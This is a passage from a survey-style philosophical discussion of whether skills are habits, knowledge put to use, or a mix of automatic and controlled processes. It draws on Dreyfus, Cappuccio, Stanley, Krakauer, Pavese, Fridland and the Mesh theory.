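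Barry Smith (1988), in *Knowing How vs. Knowing That*, describes another of Merleau-Ponty's observations, that people who can write on paper can also write on a blackboard or in sand. The muscles and the size of the movements change, but the writer doesn't have to learn to write again, so what they learned cannot have been a fixed series of muscle contractions. For Merleau-Ponty, this ability to adapt distinguishes human learning from drill, which at best enables someone to copy earlier responses.

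The organist's case is strong evidence that not all habits are chains of fixed movements. It is weaker evidence that his skill doesn't depend on knowledge. Merleau-Ponty introduces the case with the words "it is said", so it is a report, not an experiment, and the organist may well do some deliberate thinking during the hour. He presumably also knows a good deal about organs in general, which would help him learn a new one. An intellectualist could say that he uses this knowledge without reciting it.

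### Dreyfus's stages

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher influenced by Merleau-Ponty, turned this picture of habit into a theory of how people become experts. He developed it with his brother Stuart, and they set it out in *Mind over Machine* (1986). The theory describes five stages, which can be seen in someone learning to drive.

1. A novice follows rules that mention only features anyone could pick out, such as "change to second gear at ten miles an hour".
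2. An advanced beginner also uses features that have to be learned from experience, such as the sound of a straining engine. According to Smith, people at this stage recognise such features without being able to say how.
3. A competent performer has learned too many rules to apply them all at once, and so chooses a plan that determines what matters. A driver in a hurry may pay attention to the traffic and ignore the scenery and the comfort of the passengers.
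4. A proficient performer is more involved in the task and sees at once what matters, but still has to decide what to do about it. On a wet bend the driver feels that the car is going too fast, and then considers whether to brake or to ease off the accelerator.
5. An expert sees what matters and responds directly. The driver's foot comes off the accelerator without any comparison of the options.

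Dreyfus called the expert's condition "absorbed coping". He rejected the objection that experts still follow the rules they learned as novices, only unconsciously, and compared those rules to training wheels on a bicycle. In a passage that Cappuccio (2023) quotes in *Dreyfus is right*, Dreyfus says nobody thinks that when a child learns to ride, the training wheels are still there but invisible.

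The analogy explains Dreyfus's view well but does little to support it. Whether experts stop following the rules probably depends on the skill. Ryle's chess player stops reciting the rules but still applies them, whereas an expert driver often breaks the rule about ten miles an hour and drives better as a result.

Dreyfus claims both that expert action needs no thought and that it is intelligent. Either claim could be true without the other. A sleepwalker who finds the front door acts without thought and perhaps without intelligence. A chess player who finds the right move after ten minutes acts intelligently, but with a great deal of thought. The speed and ease of experts support at most the first claim. To support the second, Dreyfus needs evidence that experts respond well to differences between situations, including unfamiliar ones.

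The first claim is also ambiguous. Ryle would accept it if "thought" means stopping to deliberate, but not if it has his "hospitable" sense. Dreyfus went further and held that deliberate self-monitoring interferes with absorbed coping, so a person who begins to monitor themselves stops acting as an expert.

### Cappuccio's defence of Dreyfus

At a conference in Oslo in 2006, someone told Dreyfus that professional downhill skiers often study their posture, predict the condition of the snow and make tactical decisions on the way down. According to Cappuccio, Dreyfus replied that a skier who does this has stopped performing as an expert for that moment. Most philosophers who have discussed the story think he was wrong.

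Cappuccio thinks he was right, and defends a position he calls Radical Habitualism, which consists of two claims. The first is that an action is under skilful control only if habits contribute to that control. Nearly everyone sympathetic to habit accepts this. The second is that control by habit and control by knowledge of facts and rules exclude each other, so the more an action depends on one, the less it depends on the other. Such knowledge includes instructions, diagrams and recipes. Together the claims imply that this knowledge cannot make a performance more skilful, and makes it less skilful to the extent that it controls the performance. Philosophers who accept only the first claim can say that habit and knowledge both contribute to skill.

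Knowledge often seems to improve performance, which is an obvious difficulty for this view. Cappuccio answers that it rarely does, that its content is not what makes the difference when it seems to help, and that a good result is not enough to prove expertise. In his example, a cook who reads the temperature off a meat thermometer may serve a better steak without having become any better at judging one. He also restricts skill to performances in which the manner of doing something matters. Handwriting can be skilful, but filling in a form is not, because how one writes makes no difference to the form.

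Results alone don't prove skill, since better wax makes a skier faster without adding to her ability. But learning to read the snow and choose a line accordingly does seem to be part of that ability. The fastest skier wins a downhill race, so it is hard to see why a skier who regularly wins by making such judgements should count as less skilful for making them. If a skill is an ability to achieve a kind of goal, this skier has more of it. Cappuccio can use "skill" more narrowly, but then part of his disagreement with his critics is about the word. Experiments on what experts attend to can test his separate claim that knowledge rarely helps.

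### Motor habits in sport

Three years earlier, Cappuccio, Miyahara and Ilundáin-Agurruza (2020) defended a milder view in *Wax On, Wax Off!*. They argue that sporting skill relies mainly on habits, but that deliberate control can still help with strategy and planning. In their view, a movement can have a purpose even if the agent has no explicit idea of its goal. A habitual movement can have what Merleau-Ponty called motor intentionality, meaning that it is directed at something and adapts to it without the agent deliberating or representing the goal. A goalkeeper's hands, for instance, go to where the ball will be and open to suit its size and speed.

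The title of Cappuccio and colleagues' paper refers to the 1984 film *The Karate Kid*, in which a karate teacher makes a boy repeat circular waxing movements without telling him that they are also blocking movements. They use the story as a thought experiment and conclude that mindless-looking repetition can contribute to a new skill even when the learner does not know its purpose, because it gives the learner movements to vary and build on.

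Expert martial artists disagree about whether the method would work. The teacher also chose the movements because he knows what they are for. So even if the method worked, the story would show that repetition can build part of a skill, which Ryle also accepted, but not how the boy comes to use the right block at the right time.

### Bernstein's blacksmiths and the enactivist argument

There is better evidence that practised movements are flexible. In 1930 the Soviet neurophysiologist Nikolai Bernstein published a study of professional blacksmiths cutting metal with a hammer and chisel. Huffermann reports that their joint angles varied a good deal from one stroke to the next, while the path of the hammer varied little. Bernstein called this "repetition without repetition".

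The joints can vary more than the hammer because variation in one joint can offset variation in another. Suppose that the height of the hammer is the sum of a contribution from the shoulder and one from the elbow, each with a standard deviation of 2 cm across strokes. If the two vary independently, the standard deviation of the height is √(4 + 4), or about 2.8 cm. Now suppose that the elbow tends to be low when the shoulder is high, with a correlation of −0.9. The standard deviation of the height falls to √(4 + 4 − 7.2), or about 0.9 cm, although each joint varies as much as before. Movement researchers use more elaborate versions of this comparison to separate variation that leaves the result unchanged from variation that changes it.

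One could object that blacksmiths are skilled workers, so the study provides no evidence about mere habits. Huffermann answers that later studies found the same kind of variation in many other tasks, even after long practice.

He uses these findings to support an enactivist account of habit. Enactivists hold that acting in the world is part of cognition, not just a result of it. They describe habits as self-sustaining patterns of activity: each repetition makes the next more likely, and the habit fades if people stop repeating it. On this view, intelligence is the ability to fit behaviour to a changing context, and habits have it to some degree because they adjust to each occasion. Huffermann expects Ryle's followers to object that these small variations do not amount to intelligence. He replies that this draws an arbitrary line unless they can explain what intelligence is.

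They can explain at least part of it, because Ryle distinguished between meeting a standard and applying one. Clockmakers have long built pendulums from rods of two metals whose expansions cancel out in warm weather, so that the pendulum stays the same length. Nobody thinks such a clock is intelligent, so compensating for variation is not enough to make an action intelligent. The blacksmith's case is stronger because he learned to compensate through practice, and because he would presumably notice and correct a bad stroke. By Ryle's standard, this readiness to notice and correct makes the stroke intelligent more than the variation in his joints does.

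### When the goal changes

The organist and the blacksmiths both adjust their movements to a goal that stays the same, but they could still be rigid about the goal itself. Suppose a customer asks a blacksmith to score the metal lightly instead of cutting through it. If his arm corrects every departure from the usual blow, it might correct the lighter blow too. Ravaisson described a similar case, in which a habit keeps aiming at a goal the person no longer has. He wrote that a man accustomed to forceful movements of the hands and fingers writes less firmly than others, because he involuntarily overshoots any goal that calls for less than his usual effort.

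Cappuccio and colleagues, who hold the milder view, can reply that deliberate control can set the strategy while habits carry it out. This is plausible, but it gives up part of the original claim. If the blacksmith hits more softly because he has decided to, his habit explains how he hits so accurately, but something else explains why the blow suits what he now wants. This is close to the view that a skill is a mixture of automatic and controlled parts.

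Cappuccio can no longer give this answer, because he now holds that even strategic decisions contribute to skill only as habits. He could say that a new goal changes how the situation looks to an expert. A footballer whose team is losing with five minutes left sees, without having to deliberate, openings for a forward pass that she would have ignored an hour earlier. He also cites the American pragmatist John Dewey, who held that habits make people sensitive to whole classes of stimuli and are not tied to stereotyped situations.

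This works well for aims that come up in practice, such as scoring when a goal behind. It works less well for a new aim that is given in words. Suppose the coach says at half-time that, because of a result elsewhere, the team will go through if it loses by no more than one goal. The players may never have practised for this, yet they can play differently at once because they understand the sentence. Cappuccio could reply that the sentence only sets up the performance and that habits then control it. But the players may have to keep the new aim in mind as the score changes, and then their knowledge would keep guiding how they play.

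Enactivists also reply that habits form networks in which some restrain others, so a person can respond to a change in circumstances while still acting from habit. Huffermann points out that a habitual smoker does not smoke at a funeral, and may smoke less when there is a newborn in the house. But it may be respect for the mourners that restrains the smoker at the funeral, which would show flexibility in the smoker rather than in the habit of smoking.

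Sandreschi de Robertis explains that Paul Ricoeur, a later French philosopher, distinguished the structure of a habitual act from its release, meaning what sets it off. When only the structure is automatic, the agent can more easily perform the act at will, as a pianist can with a practised scale. The danger comes when the release is automatic too. Evidence that movements adapt to each occasion concerns the structure, so it cannot show whether the act still starts and stops as the agent's goals require.

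### Is the thesis trivial?

The other main objection is that the thesis gets its plausibility from a very broad sense of "habit". Enactivists apply the word to walking, cooking, smoking and writing a novel. Ryle could accept that skills are habits in this sense and change only his terminology. He would still draw his old contrast, but between intelligent habits and blind ones.

Defenders can reply that it is not trivial to deny that habits are mechanical. A widely used review by the psychologists Wendy Wood and Dennis Rünger, which Huffermann quotes, defines habit in the narrow sense, as insensitive to short-term changes in goals. If the practised responses that psychologists study usually adjust to such changes, that definition covers much less of human life than its users tend to assume. But this reply depends on evidence that the responses adjust when goals change, and variation in joint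 angles does not provide it.

A second reply is to make the thesis more specific. Cappuccio's claim that habit and knowledge exclude each other in the control of an action is not trivial, since a skier who does better by thinking about the snow would count against it. The claim that skilful control always involves habit also has content, since a prodigy who performs well at the first attempt might be an exception. However, the first claim is bolder but less plausible, and the second implies only that skills need habits, not that they are habits.

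A defender of the full thesis must also explain how a tendency to act could amount to an ability to succeed. The best answer comes from Ravaisson, who observed that repetition produces both ease and inclination. In his account of moral education, which Lyceum Institute's *Ravaisson on the Formation of Second Nature* (2023) reprints in English, virtue is tiring at first and becomes attractive through practice, so a person who gets better at helping others also comes to want to help. Dewey likewise thought that habits supply both desires and working capacities. Many skills may well develop this way, but an ability is still different from a tendency, since a strong swimmer can have no urge to swim.

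## The view that skill is knowledge put to use

Intellectualists hold that a skilled action owes its intelligence to the agent's knowledge of facts. This view fits well with the footballers who change how they play on hearing that a one-goal defeat is good enough, because the change comes from a fact they have just learned. A fielder who catches a hard-hit ball is a more difficult case, since he has no time to consider any facts.

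### Knowledge that nobody rehearses

The usual answer relies on a 1975 example from the philosopher Carl Ginet. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door. They act on their knowledge that this will open it, without putting that knowledge into words or thinking about it. Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, use the example to argue that people can act automatically on knowledge of a fact. If so, an expert's speed and ease are not evidence that the expert acts without knowledge.

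Stanley and Williamson also compare knowing how to do something with knowing when to do it. A baseball outfielder catches a fly ball automatically, and he raises his glove at the right moment just as automatically. Knowing when to raise it means knowing the answer to a question, and so knowing a fact. Anyone who thinks automaticity keeps knowing how from being knowledge of facts has to say the same about knowing when.

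Ginet's example is also the standard reply to Ryle's regress argument, which assumes that using a piece of knowledge takes a separate act of considering it. Noë (2005), who criticizes the reply in *Against intellectualism*, describes how Stanley and Williamson (2001) attacked this assumption. They accept that doing something implies knowing how to do it, provided it is the kind of thing people can do intentionally. Considering a proposition would then require know-how only if it were an intentional act, and the person leaving the room performs no such act. That person may consider the fact in some weaker sense, without meaning to, but this kind of considering just happens, as digestion does. It therefore requires no know-how, and the regress never starts.

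According to *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016), most philosophers now think that Ginet refuted the regress argument. But Pavese, herself an intellectualist, points out in *The Epistemology of Skills* that the regress can start from a weaker assumption, that skilled action requires using knowledge. If people can use knowledge more or less skilfully, each use seems to require a further use of knowledge. Ryle's weak chess player, who memorises every tip and misapplies them all, shows why this worry should be taken seriously.

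Intellectualists must therefore hold that, at some point, a person can use knowledge without further skill. Stanley and Williamson say that a skill is a disposition to acquire the right knowledge, and that this disposition need not be a skill at acquiring it. Some dispositions, such as fragility, are not skills. Such proposals stop the regress, but they leave open whether the knowledge itself or the readiness to use it makes the action intelligent.

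### Knowing what to do now

The weak chess player can recite general advice, so the knowledge he lacks must be of another kind. Stanley and Williamson think that a skilled person's knowledge is largely about the situation in front of them. They define skill at an activity as a disposition to form knowledge suitable for guiding particular instances of it. A good conversationalist has no formula for when to speak, but she knows at one moment that she should speak now and at another that she should stop. On this account, the chess player fails to see that a certain tip applies to the position in front of him.

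Dreyfus inferred that because experts do not rely on general rules, they do not act on reasons at all. This inference fails if facts about a particular situation, such as an archer's bow, the wind and the target, can also be reasons.

Stanley and Williamson support this view with research on cricket. A ball bowled at 160 km per hour travels about 18 metres to the batsman in about 0.4 seconds. Advanced batsmen gain time by using the motion of the bowler's arm and hand before release. Novice, skilled and elite players differ in the information they pick up. Stanley and Williamson conclude that skill in such sports includes a disposition to know where the ball will go.

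The research shows that experts pick up information early, but Dreyfus could say that they simply see how to respond. Anderson observed that people can put one fact to many uses, which suggests a way to decide. If a batsman can also use what he sees to leave the ball alone, or to predict its path from the stands, he seems to know something about the ball rather than just have a trained response to the bowler's arm.

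Defining skill as a disposition to know also separates it from strength. Stanley and Williamson imagine two people with the same technique, one of whom can bench-press 100 pounds and the other 150. By this definition, they are equally skilled. It also implies that a tennis player whose shoulder is ruined may be as skilled as ever if she still knows where to go and when to swing. Most people would probably say that she still understands the game but has lost some of her skill.

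### Stanley and Krakauer on knowledge and precision

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, divide motor skill into knowledge of what to do, such as which stroke to play and how to begin it, and the precision of the chosen movement, which they call motor acuity. Acuity improves when the movement becomes smoother and varies less between attempts.

Stanley and Krakauer deny that acuity is knowledge, and compare it to sharpness of perception. In one experiment, people who trained on moving displays below the threshold of awareness later did better on displays above it, even though they had not paid attention to what they were learning. Stanley and Krakauer hold that an ability that can improve this way is not a skill, though a skill may depend on it.

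The knowledge covers more than the first move. A tennis player who has begun a groundstroke may switch to a drop shot when she sees where her opponent is. She doesn't have to be able to describe what she knows. Stanley and Krakauer give the example of a punch-drunk boxer who cannot explain how to fight a left-hander, but can throw the punches and say "this is how you do it". They also reinterpret the case of H.M., an amnesic patient who improved at a drawing task, by pointing out that he received fresh instructions every day.

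Stanley and Krakauer's minimum requirement, knowing what to do to start the activity, is easy to meet. A complete beginner knows that archery involves fitting an arrow to a bow, and Ryle could accept that. Their more interesting claim is that experts keep gaining knowledge and so keep choosing better actions. They mention the Fosbury flop, in which high jumpers go over the bar backwards. An expert jumper had to learn about this new technique before practice could make her precise at it.

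The commentary *Knowledge of facts mediate “continuous improvement” in elite sport* (Toner, 2014) supports this view with studies of golfers. Elite players used the time before a shot to work out how the wind would affect the ball and to identify the risks of a particular stroke. In training, coaches use drills that contrast a faulty movement with the correct one, so that the athlete understands the difference. These examples count against the idea that experts no longer rely on knowledge of facts. But a golfer plans while the ball lies still, and her reports of that planning do not show what guides the swing.

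In their commentary *Knowledge and skill* (2013), Van Dijk and Bongers agree that skill and knowledge belong together, but deny that knowledge is a separate state that comes first and then directs the movement. They read Dreyfus as saying that experts know a great deal, and that their knowledge lies in how they deal with concrete situations rather than in hidden propositions.

If Van Dijk and Bongers are right about Dreyfus, he and Stanley disagree less than they appear to. But Van Dijk and Bongers' own view makes it hard to explain a skilled performance by the performer's knowledge. If an expert's knowing what to do is just her doing it well, her knowledge cannot also be the reason she does it well. Intellectualists need the expert's knowledge to have other effects too, such as enabling her to plan, correct a pupil or try a new technique.

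Intellectualists can also make knowledge too easy to have. Stanley and Krakauer see much wisdom in Robert Stalnaker's view that knowing a fact means having information and being able to use it to guide one's actions. On this view, a dog that times its leap at a Frisbee may well know facts about when to leap. Ryle could accept this kind of knowledge, since it already includes the ability to use the information. Stanley and Williamson acknowledge that, according to Stalnaker, the resulting position is not intellectualism in Ryle's sense.

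### Krakauer's intelligent reflexes

Some responses are so fast that it seems odd to credit them to knowledge. *The intelligent reflex* (Krakauer, 2019) discusses how people respond when something suddenly pushes or pulls their arm. A simple stretch reflex begins within 20 to 50 milliseconds, and a voluntary response takes more than 100. The long-latency stretch reflex comes between them, too early to be an ordinary voluntary response, but it can still depend on what the person is trying to do.

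In a 1981 experiment, David Marsden and colleagues had people crouch and use their left hand to hold a handle that could suddenly pull them off balance. They held either a table or a teacup with their right hand. When the handle moved, the long-latency reflex in the right arm helped brace the body against the table, but it reversed when the person was holding the cup, which kept the tea from spilling. In a 2012 experiment, people were unexpectedly bumped while reaching for a target. Their reflexes brought the hand back towards the target if it was a small circle, but let the hand move with the bump if it was a long rectangle.

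Krakauer calls these responses intelligent because they are flexible and goal-directed, unlike habits, which he defines as responses that occur regardless of context. He also argues that practice can produce intelligent reflexes. People first work out what to do from instructions, then store the result so they can retrieve it without working it out again. He calls this caching and gives the example of a cash-machine PIN that he can type but no longer recite.

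The experiments are good evidence that a response can be automatic and still suit the task, but weaker evidence that knowledge of facts guides it. Marsden and colleagues noted that the arm's reaction may conflict with what the person consciously thinks is appropriate. Both responses were also available immediately, so neither shows practice turning knowledge into a reflex. Krakauer does cite other studies in which people acquired such reflexes over many trials.

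Krakauer's typing of his PIN is a doubtful example of an intelligent response. If the bank issued a new number, he might well keep typing the old one. He says that reflexes and habits contain "past intelligence", but a clock also contains the past intelligence of its maker. Whether the typing is intelligent now depends on what happens when the number changes.

In *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How*, Najenson and Fresco (2021) count caching among the ways intellectualists explain automatic action, and ask what long practice adds to an expert's knowledge. If practice only makes old instructions quicker to retrieve, an expert with twenty years' experience may know no more than she did as a novice.

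### Pavese on how skills differ from habits

In *Skill*, the opening chapter of her book *The Practical Mind*, Pavese (2026) reserves the word "skill" for learned abilities to do something intentionally, so reliable success is not enough. In her example, Susie believes that she annoys John by smoking, but he is actually annoyed by her having something on her lips. Susie succeeds every time she tries, yet Pavese says she annoys him neither intentionally nor skilfully.

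Pavese accepts that people also acquire habits, often to reach their goals, and that habitual behaviour can be intentional. Skills and habits differ mainly in control. She defines guidance as the capacity to adjust an action while it is under way and its goal stays the same. Agentive control is the capacity to adjust to changes in the goal as well, and at a minimum to start, refrain from and stop the action. Bernstein's blacksmiths showed guidance by keeping the hammer on its path. A blacksmith who strikes more lightly at a customer's request also shows agentive control. A driver in a car with the steering wheel on the unfamiliar side may reach smoothly towards the door for the gear lever, but this movement no longer follows what he wants.

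Skills and habits also differ in how they start. Surroundings alone can trigger what Pavese calls a mere habit, even against the person's intentions, whereas a person can use a skill without such a prompt. She cites people with apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement, who may be unable to make a gesture on request but still make it in its usual setting.

Rote repetition can be enough to acquire a habit, but Pavese thinks that acquiring a skill always involves thinking about what one is doing and looking for mistakes. Rewards can still play a part in her view. In what psychologists call model-free learning, a reward strengthens a response, which then persists even if the reward loses its value. In model-based learning, the learner represents the outcome of a response and changes what they do when that outcome is no longer worth having. Pavese considers model-based learning a suitable account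 of how people acquire skills.

Pavese's view of intentional action creates a puzzle about how learning begins, which she discusses in *The Epistemology of Skills*. People acquire the skill of playing the piano by practising. If practising means playing intentionally, and playing intentionally already takes some skill, nobody can start. She answers that practice requires playing, but a beginner's playing need not be intentional. This sounds odd when a child picks out a tune on purpose. Pavese could reply that the child presses the keys intentionally but still gets the tune right partly by luck.

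### Two-way powers and mistakes on purpose

Pavese compares expert control to what Aristotle called a two-way power. A person can exercise such a power by doing something, refraining from it, or doing the contrary, depending on what they want. A chess player who wants to lose may see that castling would save her and make another move, and this does not count against her skill. Virtues are different, because choosing not to be generous when the occasion requires it makes a person less generous.

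Control of this kind grows with expertise. A beginning banjo player can decide whether to start or stop a song, but can play it only one way. An expert can add a part, leave one out or play a wrong note on purpose. Pavese also describes a gymnast who teaches a back walkover by demonstrating the faulty shoulder positions novices tend to use.

One of the better arguments for intellectualism is based on voluntary mistakes. Aristotle thought that medical knowledge enables a doctor to produce disease as well as health, because the same account explains both. Stanley and Krakauer likewise explain voluntary control by the agent's knowledge of what she could do. The gymnast seems to know the right position and how novices depart from it, which would explain why she can produce either.

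The argument works less well for holding back, because being able to refrain from an action is weak evidence that detailed knowledge guides it. Anyone can decide not to lift an arm, and Pavese grants that such basic actions can be under agentive control even though they leave little room for improvement.

### When a skill becomes a habit

Pavese allows that skills can involve habits. Tennis players, for example, rely on patterns of hand-eye coordination that they acquire partly through plain repetition. Some of their responses may be too quick for them to choose. But they can still have agentive control over the performance as a whole, because they can opt out or deliberately make mistakes in other parts of it.

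Pavese also denies that commuting on autopilot is merely habitual, because the commuter can decide to stay at home, turn back halfway or find a way round an obstacle. She concludes that he is exercising a skill, though not to a high enough degree for people to call him skilled. A skill that became entirely habit would lose this sensitivity to goals, and in her view it would no longer be a skill.

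This last claim follows from Pavese's definitions, since by "mere habit" she means a habit in the narrow sense. The definitions don't settle whether thirty years of driving the same route could turn a driver's skill into a mere habit.

Someone who believes in intelligent habits could also accept everything Pavese says about the commuter and call the commuter's driving a habit that follows his goals. They would still disagree with Pavese about why it follows them. In *Intellectualisms* (2026), a later chapter of the book, Pavese argues that knowledge explains the distinctive features of skill, without fully identifying skills with states of knowledge.

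### The exact angle of a knee

Ellen Fridland objects that knowledge of facts does not explain the fine adjustments that make up much of a performer's skill. In *They've lost control* (2014), she describes a yogi who knows that her knee should be at 90 degrees and can sometimes put it there, but keeps practising to do it more exactly. Suppose her knee comes within ten degrees of the target in the first month and within two degrees a year later. She knew the same general fact all along, so it cannot explain why she improved.

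Stanley and Krakauer can say that her acuity improved. Fridland replies that this leaves control to a passive, automatic process, and that Dreyfus makes the same mistake even though he starts from the opposite view. Both accounts then have trouble explaining why fine control seems intelligent and how it connects with what the person intends.

Fridland develops the objection in *Skill and motor control* (2017). She argues that if fine motor control were as unintelligent as Stanley and Krakauer's division implies, it would run to completion once started and would not vary. It would also be unaffected by the overall course of the action, by meaning and by the person's intentions. She uses research on movement control to argue that skilled movements are not like this. The typists who can stop within a keystroke are one counterexample.

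Krakauer's later paper supports her on this point. A correction that begins within a tenth of a second and depends on whether the hand holds a table or a teacup is sensitive to what the person is doing. Either acuity includes such corrections and is more intelligent than Stanley and Krakauer suggested, or it excludes them and covers much less of fine motor control than their division seemed to imply.

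The yogi's improvement is also hard to call unintelligent by Ryle's standard. She notices that her knee is slightly off, corrects it and tries again, which is what he expected of someone learning a skill. This makes her extra precision different from extra strength, even if both come from exercise.

In *How to be skilful*, Buskell (2015) objects that Fridland does not allow for people using verbal cues automatically. For instance, a singer who hears the word "lift" might adjust her breathing without thinking about the word's meaning. If so, some fine adjustments may depend on knowledge that can be put into words. But the word does not specify each movement of her ribs, so it explains only part of the adjustment.

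### Practical ways of representing a task

Stanley and Pavese's further answer, as Najenson and Fresco explain it, is that a person can know the same fact in different ways. A man may see in a mirror that somebody's coat is on fire without realising that it is his own, and he will act differently once he does. Similarly, Stanley and Pavese say, someone with know-how grasps a fact about how to do something in a practical way, which depends on what they are able to do.

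As Najenson and Fresco describe Pavese's view, a practical representation breaks a task down into steps that the person's motor system can carry out. With practice, several steps become one, so an experienced cook can treat "make a white sauce" as a single step, while a beginner needs separate instructions for the butter, the flour and the milk. Since the representation includes motor commands, it can be much more detailed than the sentence "the knee should be at 90 degrees".

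Stanley and Williamson give motor acuity a role in such knowledge. They imagine a brilliant neuroscientist, paralysed from birth, who has learned everything that books on an ideal science of the brain could contain. After an operation he can move, and his motor acuity lets him grasp propositions he could not grasp before, which enable him to ride a bicycle. They also suggest that motor ability is a disposition to know, which gives it a more central place in skill than it had in Stanley's paper with Krakauer.

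Najenson and Fresco discuss the objection that motor representations may be too open-ended to have the definite content of a proposition. A ballplayer who catches two similar balls has the same intention both times but moves differently. Her belief that this is a way to catch a ball does not explain the difference. An intellectualist who adds a new proposition for each small variation risks inferring the knowledge from the movement and then using it to explain that same movement.

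The intellectualist can avoid this circle by locating the yogi's new knowledge in the errors she can detect. She may now feel that her knee is three degrees out, where she once noticed only errors of ten. She would then know that this position is wrong, and she could use that knowledge to correct herself or a pupil. If people became more precise without being able to detect or use anything new, knowledge would be a poor explanation of their progress.

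Some motor learning seems to happen without being guided by knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer cite an experiment in which people's movements adapted to a disturbance even though this went against their intentions. The yogi's progress probably includes such changes as well as what she learns by noticing her mistakes. Najenson and Fresco accordingly propose that the information behind know-how can be propositional but need not be. In *The dynamic entanglement of bodily and cognitive aspects of skill*, a review of theories of motor skill, Kimmel (2026) finds that accounts based on knowledge are too limited by themselves, as are those based on the body's interaction with its surroundings.

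## The view that practice automates parts of a skill and leaves others under control

A driver who brakes for a red light has to notice the light, decide to stop, choose a pedal and press it with the right force. Years of practice may have made some of these steps automatic and left others to her judgement. If so, the question of whether her braking is automatic has no single answer. Pavese allows something similar when she says that skills can involve habits.

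Many philosophers and psychologists now treat skilled action as partly automatic and partly controlled, but they disagree about which parts are which. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain think that cognitive and automatic control work together, with cognitive control usually handling strategy and practised routines handling the movements. Ellen Fridland thinks that the control of movement is itself intelligent. Adrian Haith, John Krakauer and Yue Du apply the words "habitual" and "automatic" to the steps that lead to an action rather than to the whole action.

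### Meshed control

Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues (2011), in *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes*, describe an elite cricketer who, with less than half a second to hit a ball travelling at 140 km per hour, sends it through a narrow gap between the fielders. The stroke is as fast as a reflex, yet it depends on where the fielders are, the state of the match and what the batsman remembers of this bowler. Sutton and colleagues conclude that he is thinking as he plays the stroke, although he has no time to deliberate. They also doubt that the distinction between habits and skills is as sharp as Ryle made it, because even someone brushing their teeth can respond to what is different that day.

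*Cognition in Skilled Action* (Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain, 2016) developed this idea into a theory called Mesh. In this theory, cognitive control includes conscious reasoning but also, as *Beyond automaticity* (Pacherie and Mylopoulos, 2021) explains, directing attention, keeping information in mind, switching between goals and holding back a wrong response. In Fitts and Posner's stages, this control fades as the skill becomes automatic, whereas in Mesh it is used for other parts of the action. For example, a batsman who no longer needs to think about his grip can attend to the field instead.

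Christensen and his co-authors call this "situation awareness", which means noticing what matters, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. It allows the batsman to form a fairly specific aim, such as driving the ball along the ground to the left of a certain fielder. They call such an aim the "gist" of an action. The gist is more detailed than a strategy such as "attack", but practised routines determine the exact movements.

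The division between strategy and execution is only rough, because cognitive control can also affect how a routine unfolds. Dreyfus thought that experts need to solve problems only when something unusual happens. Christensen and his co-authors reply that a familiar situation can still be difficult. A tennis player who has returned thousands of volleys may still find the next one from a good opponent demanding.

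If the Mesh theory is right, people should be able to cope with a large change in how they perform a skill, as long as they understand the change. Christensen and Bicknell (2022), in *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, looked for this on mountain-bike trails. Christensen, the learner, had several years' experience of mountain biking but a beginner's technique. Bicknell, a highly experienced rider, taught him to ride quite differently, and he also changed bikes during the study. They think the classical theories of skill can't explain how fluently he coped with rocky slopes and logs. His adjustments seemed too large for automatic corrections and too quick for step-by-step reasoning, and he sometimes revised or abandoned a plan while carrying it out.

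The rider also got one important technique wrong. He understood it in the abstract and thought he was using it, but Bicknell had to correct him. This suggests that a rider needs to connect general knowledge of a technique with how he controls the bike. But the study followed only one rider, who had also helped develop the theory, so it is better evidence that people can solve problems in this way than that they usually do.

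In a laboratory study, *Superior performance in skilled golfers characterized by dynamic neuromotor processes* (2021), researchers recorded the electrical activity of golfers' brains as they prepared to putt. The recordings suggested a switch from more automatic processes to cognitive control just before the stroke, which the researchers took as support for the Mesh theory. However, brain activity is an indirect sign of how someone controls a movement, and a golfer putting a still ball has more time to think about the movement than a batsman does.

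How much of a skill becomes automatic probably depends on the skill. Christensen and Bicknell contrast the high jump with competition bouldering. In the high jump, the task never varies and nearly everyone uses the Fosbury flop. In competition bouldering, climbers have four minutes to inspect an unfamiliar wall and can often get up it in several ways. In *Memory systems and the control of skilled action*, Christensen, Sutton and Bicknell argue that most skills never become fully automatic. If they are right, skilled people should still rely on declarative memory as they perform.

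### Fridland's three kinds of control

Someone who thinks skill is partly automatic and partly controlled could still regard the automatic part as unintelligent. According to Pacherie and Mylopoulos, the philosopher David Papineau, for example, thinks that athletes must keep the right intention in mind, but that the intention only selects a set of routines, which then run like conditioned reflexes. Stanley and Krakauer's division between knowledge and motor acuity is similar.

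Fridland rejects this view. In *They've lost control*, she distinguishes three kinds of control. Strategic control keeps an action in line with the agent's goals and plans. Selective attention picks out the features of the situation that matter for those goals. It is automatic, since a tennis player does not decide each time where to look, but what she notices depends on what she is trying to do. Motor control determines details such as force, angle and timing.

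Fridland's claim that motor control is intelligent relies partly on an experiment by Jörn Diedrichsen, which she discusses in *Skill and motor control*. People reached with both hands at once. In one condition, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, both hands moved a single cursor, which stayed midway between them, to a single target. Suppose something pushes the left hand 2 cm off course. If each hand has its own cursor, the left hand must move back 2 cm and the right hand doesn't need to move. If there is only one cursor, it is 1 cm off, and the hands can correct it by moving 1 cm each. Diedrichsen found that people corrected with the disturbed hand alone in the first condition and with both hands in the second.

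The movements were the same in both conditions, so the corrections must have depended on the goal. This is good evidence against the idea that a movement follows a fixed sequence once it starts. It is weaker evidence for Fridland's further claim that motor control stays sensitive to the person's intentions throughout the movement. The goal might set up a flexible correction process at the start, which then runs regardless of what the person wants. Papineau could accept this with only a small change to his view.

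To decide between these possibilities, an experimenter has to change the goal while the movement is under way. Experiments on stopping, such as Logan's with typists, do this. In another experiment that Fridland cites, novices practised a series of responses until a second task no longer interfered with the responses, and they could still stop as quickly as before. She accepts in a note that such results do not show that experts can stop sooner than novices. Stopping is also a very simple change of goal, and redirecting a fast movement to suit a new purpose would be more impressive.

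Buskell objects that Fridland's three kinds of control apply only to motor skills. A good conversationalist also adjusts as she goes along, but the fine control of her lips and tongue has little to do with how well she converses.

### Haith and Krakauer's storage principle

Haith, Krakauer and Du start with how practice changes the choice of an action. The central idea in *The multiple effects of practice* (Haith and Krakauer, 2018) is caching, the storing of answers that people have already worked out. Choosing an action can require weighing the costs and benefits of several options, which takes time and effort, so a stored answer is useful when the same choice keeps coming up.

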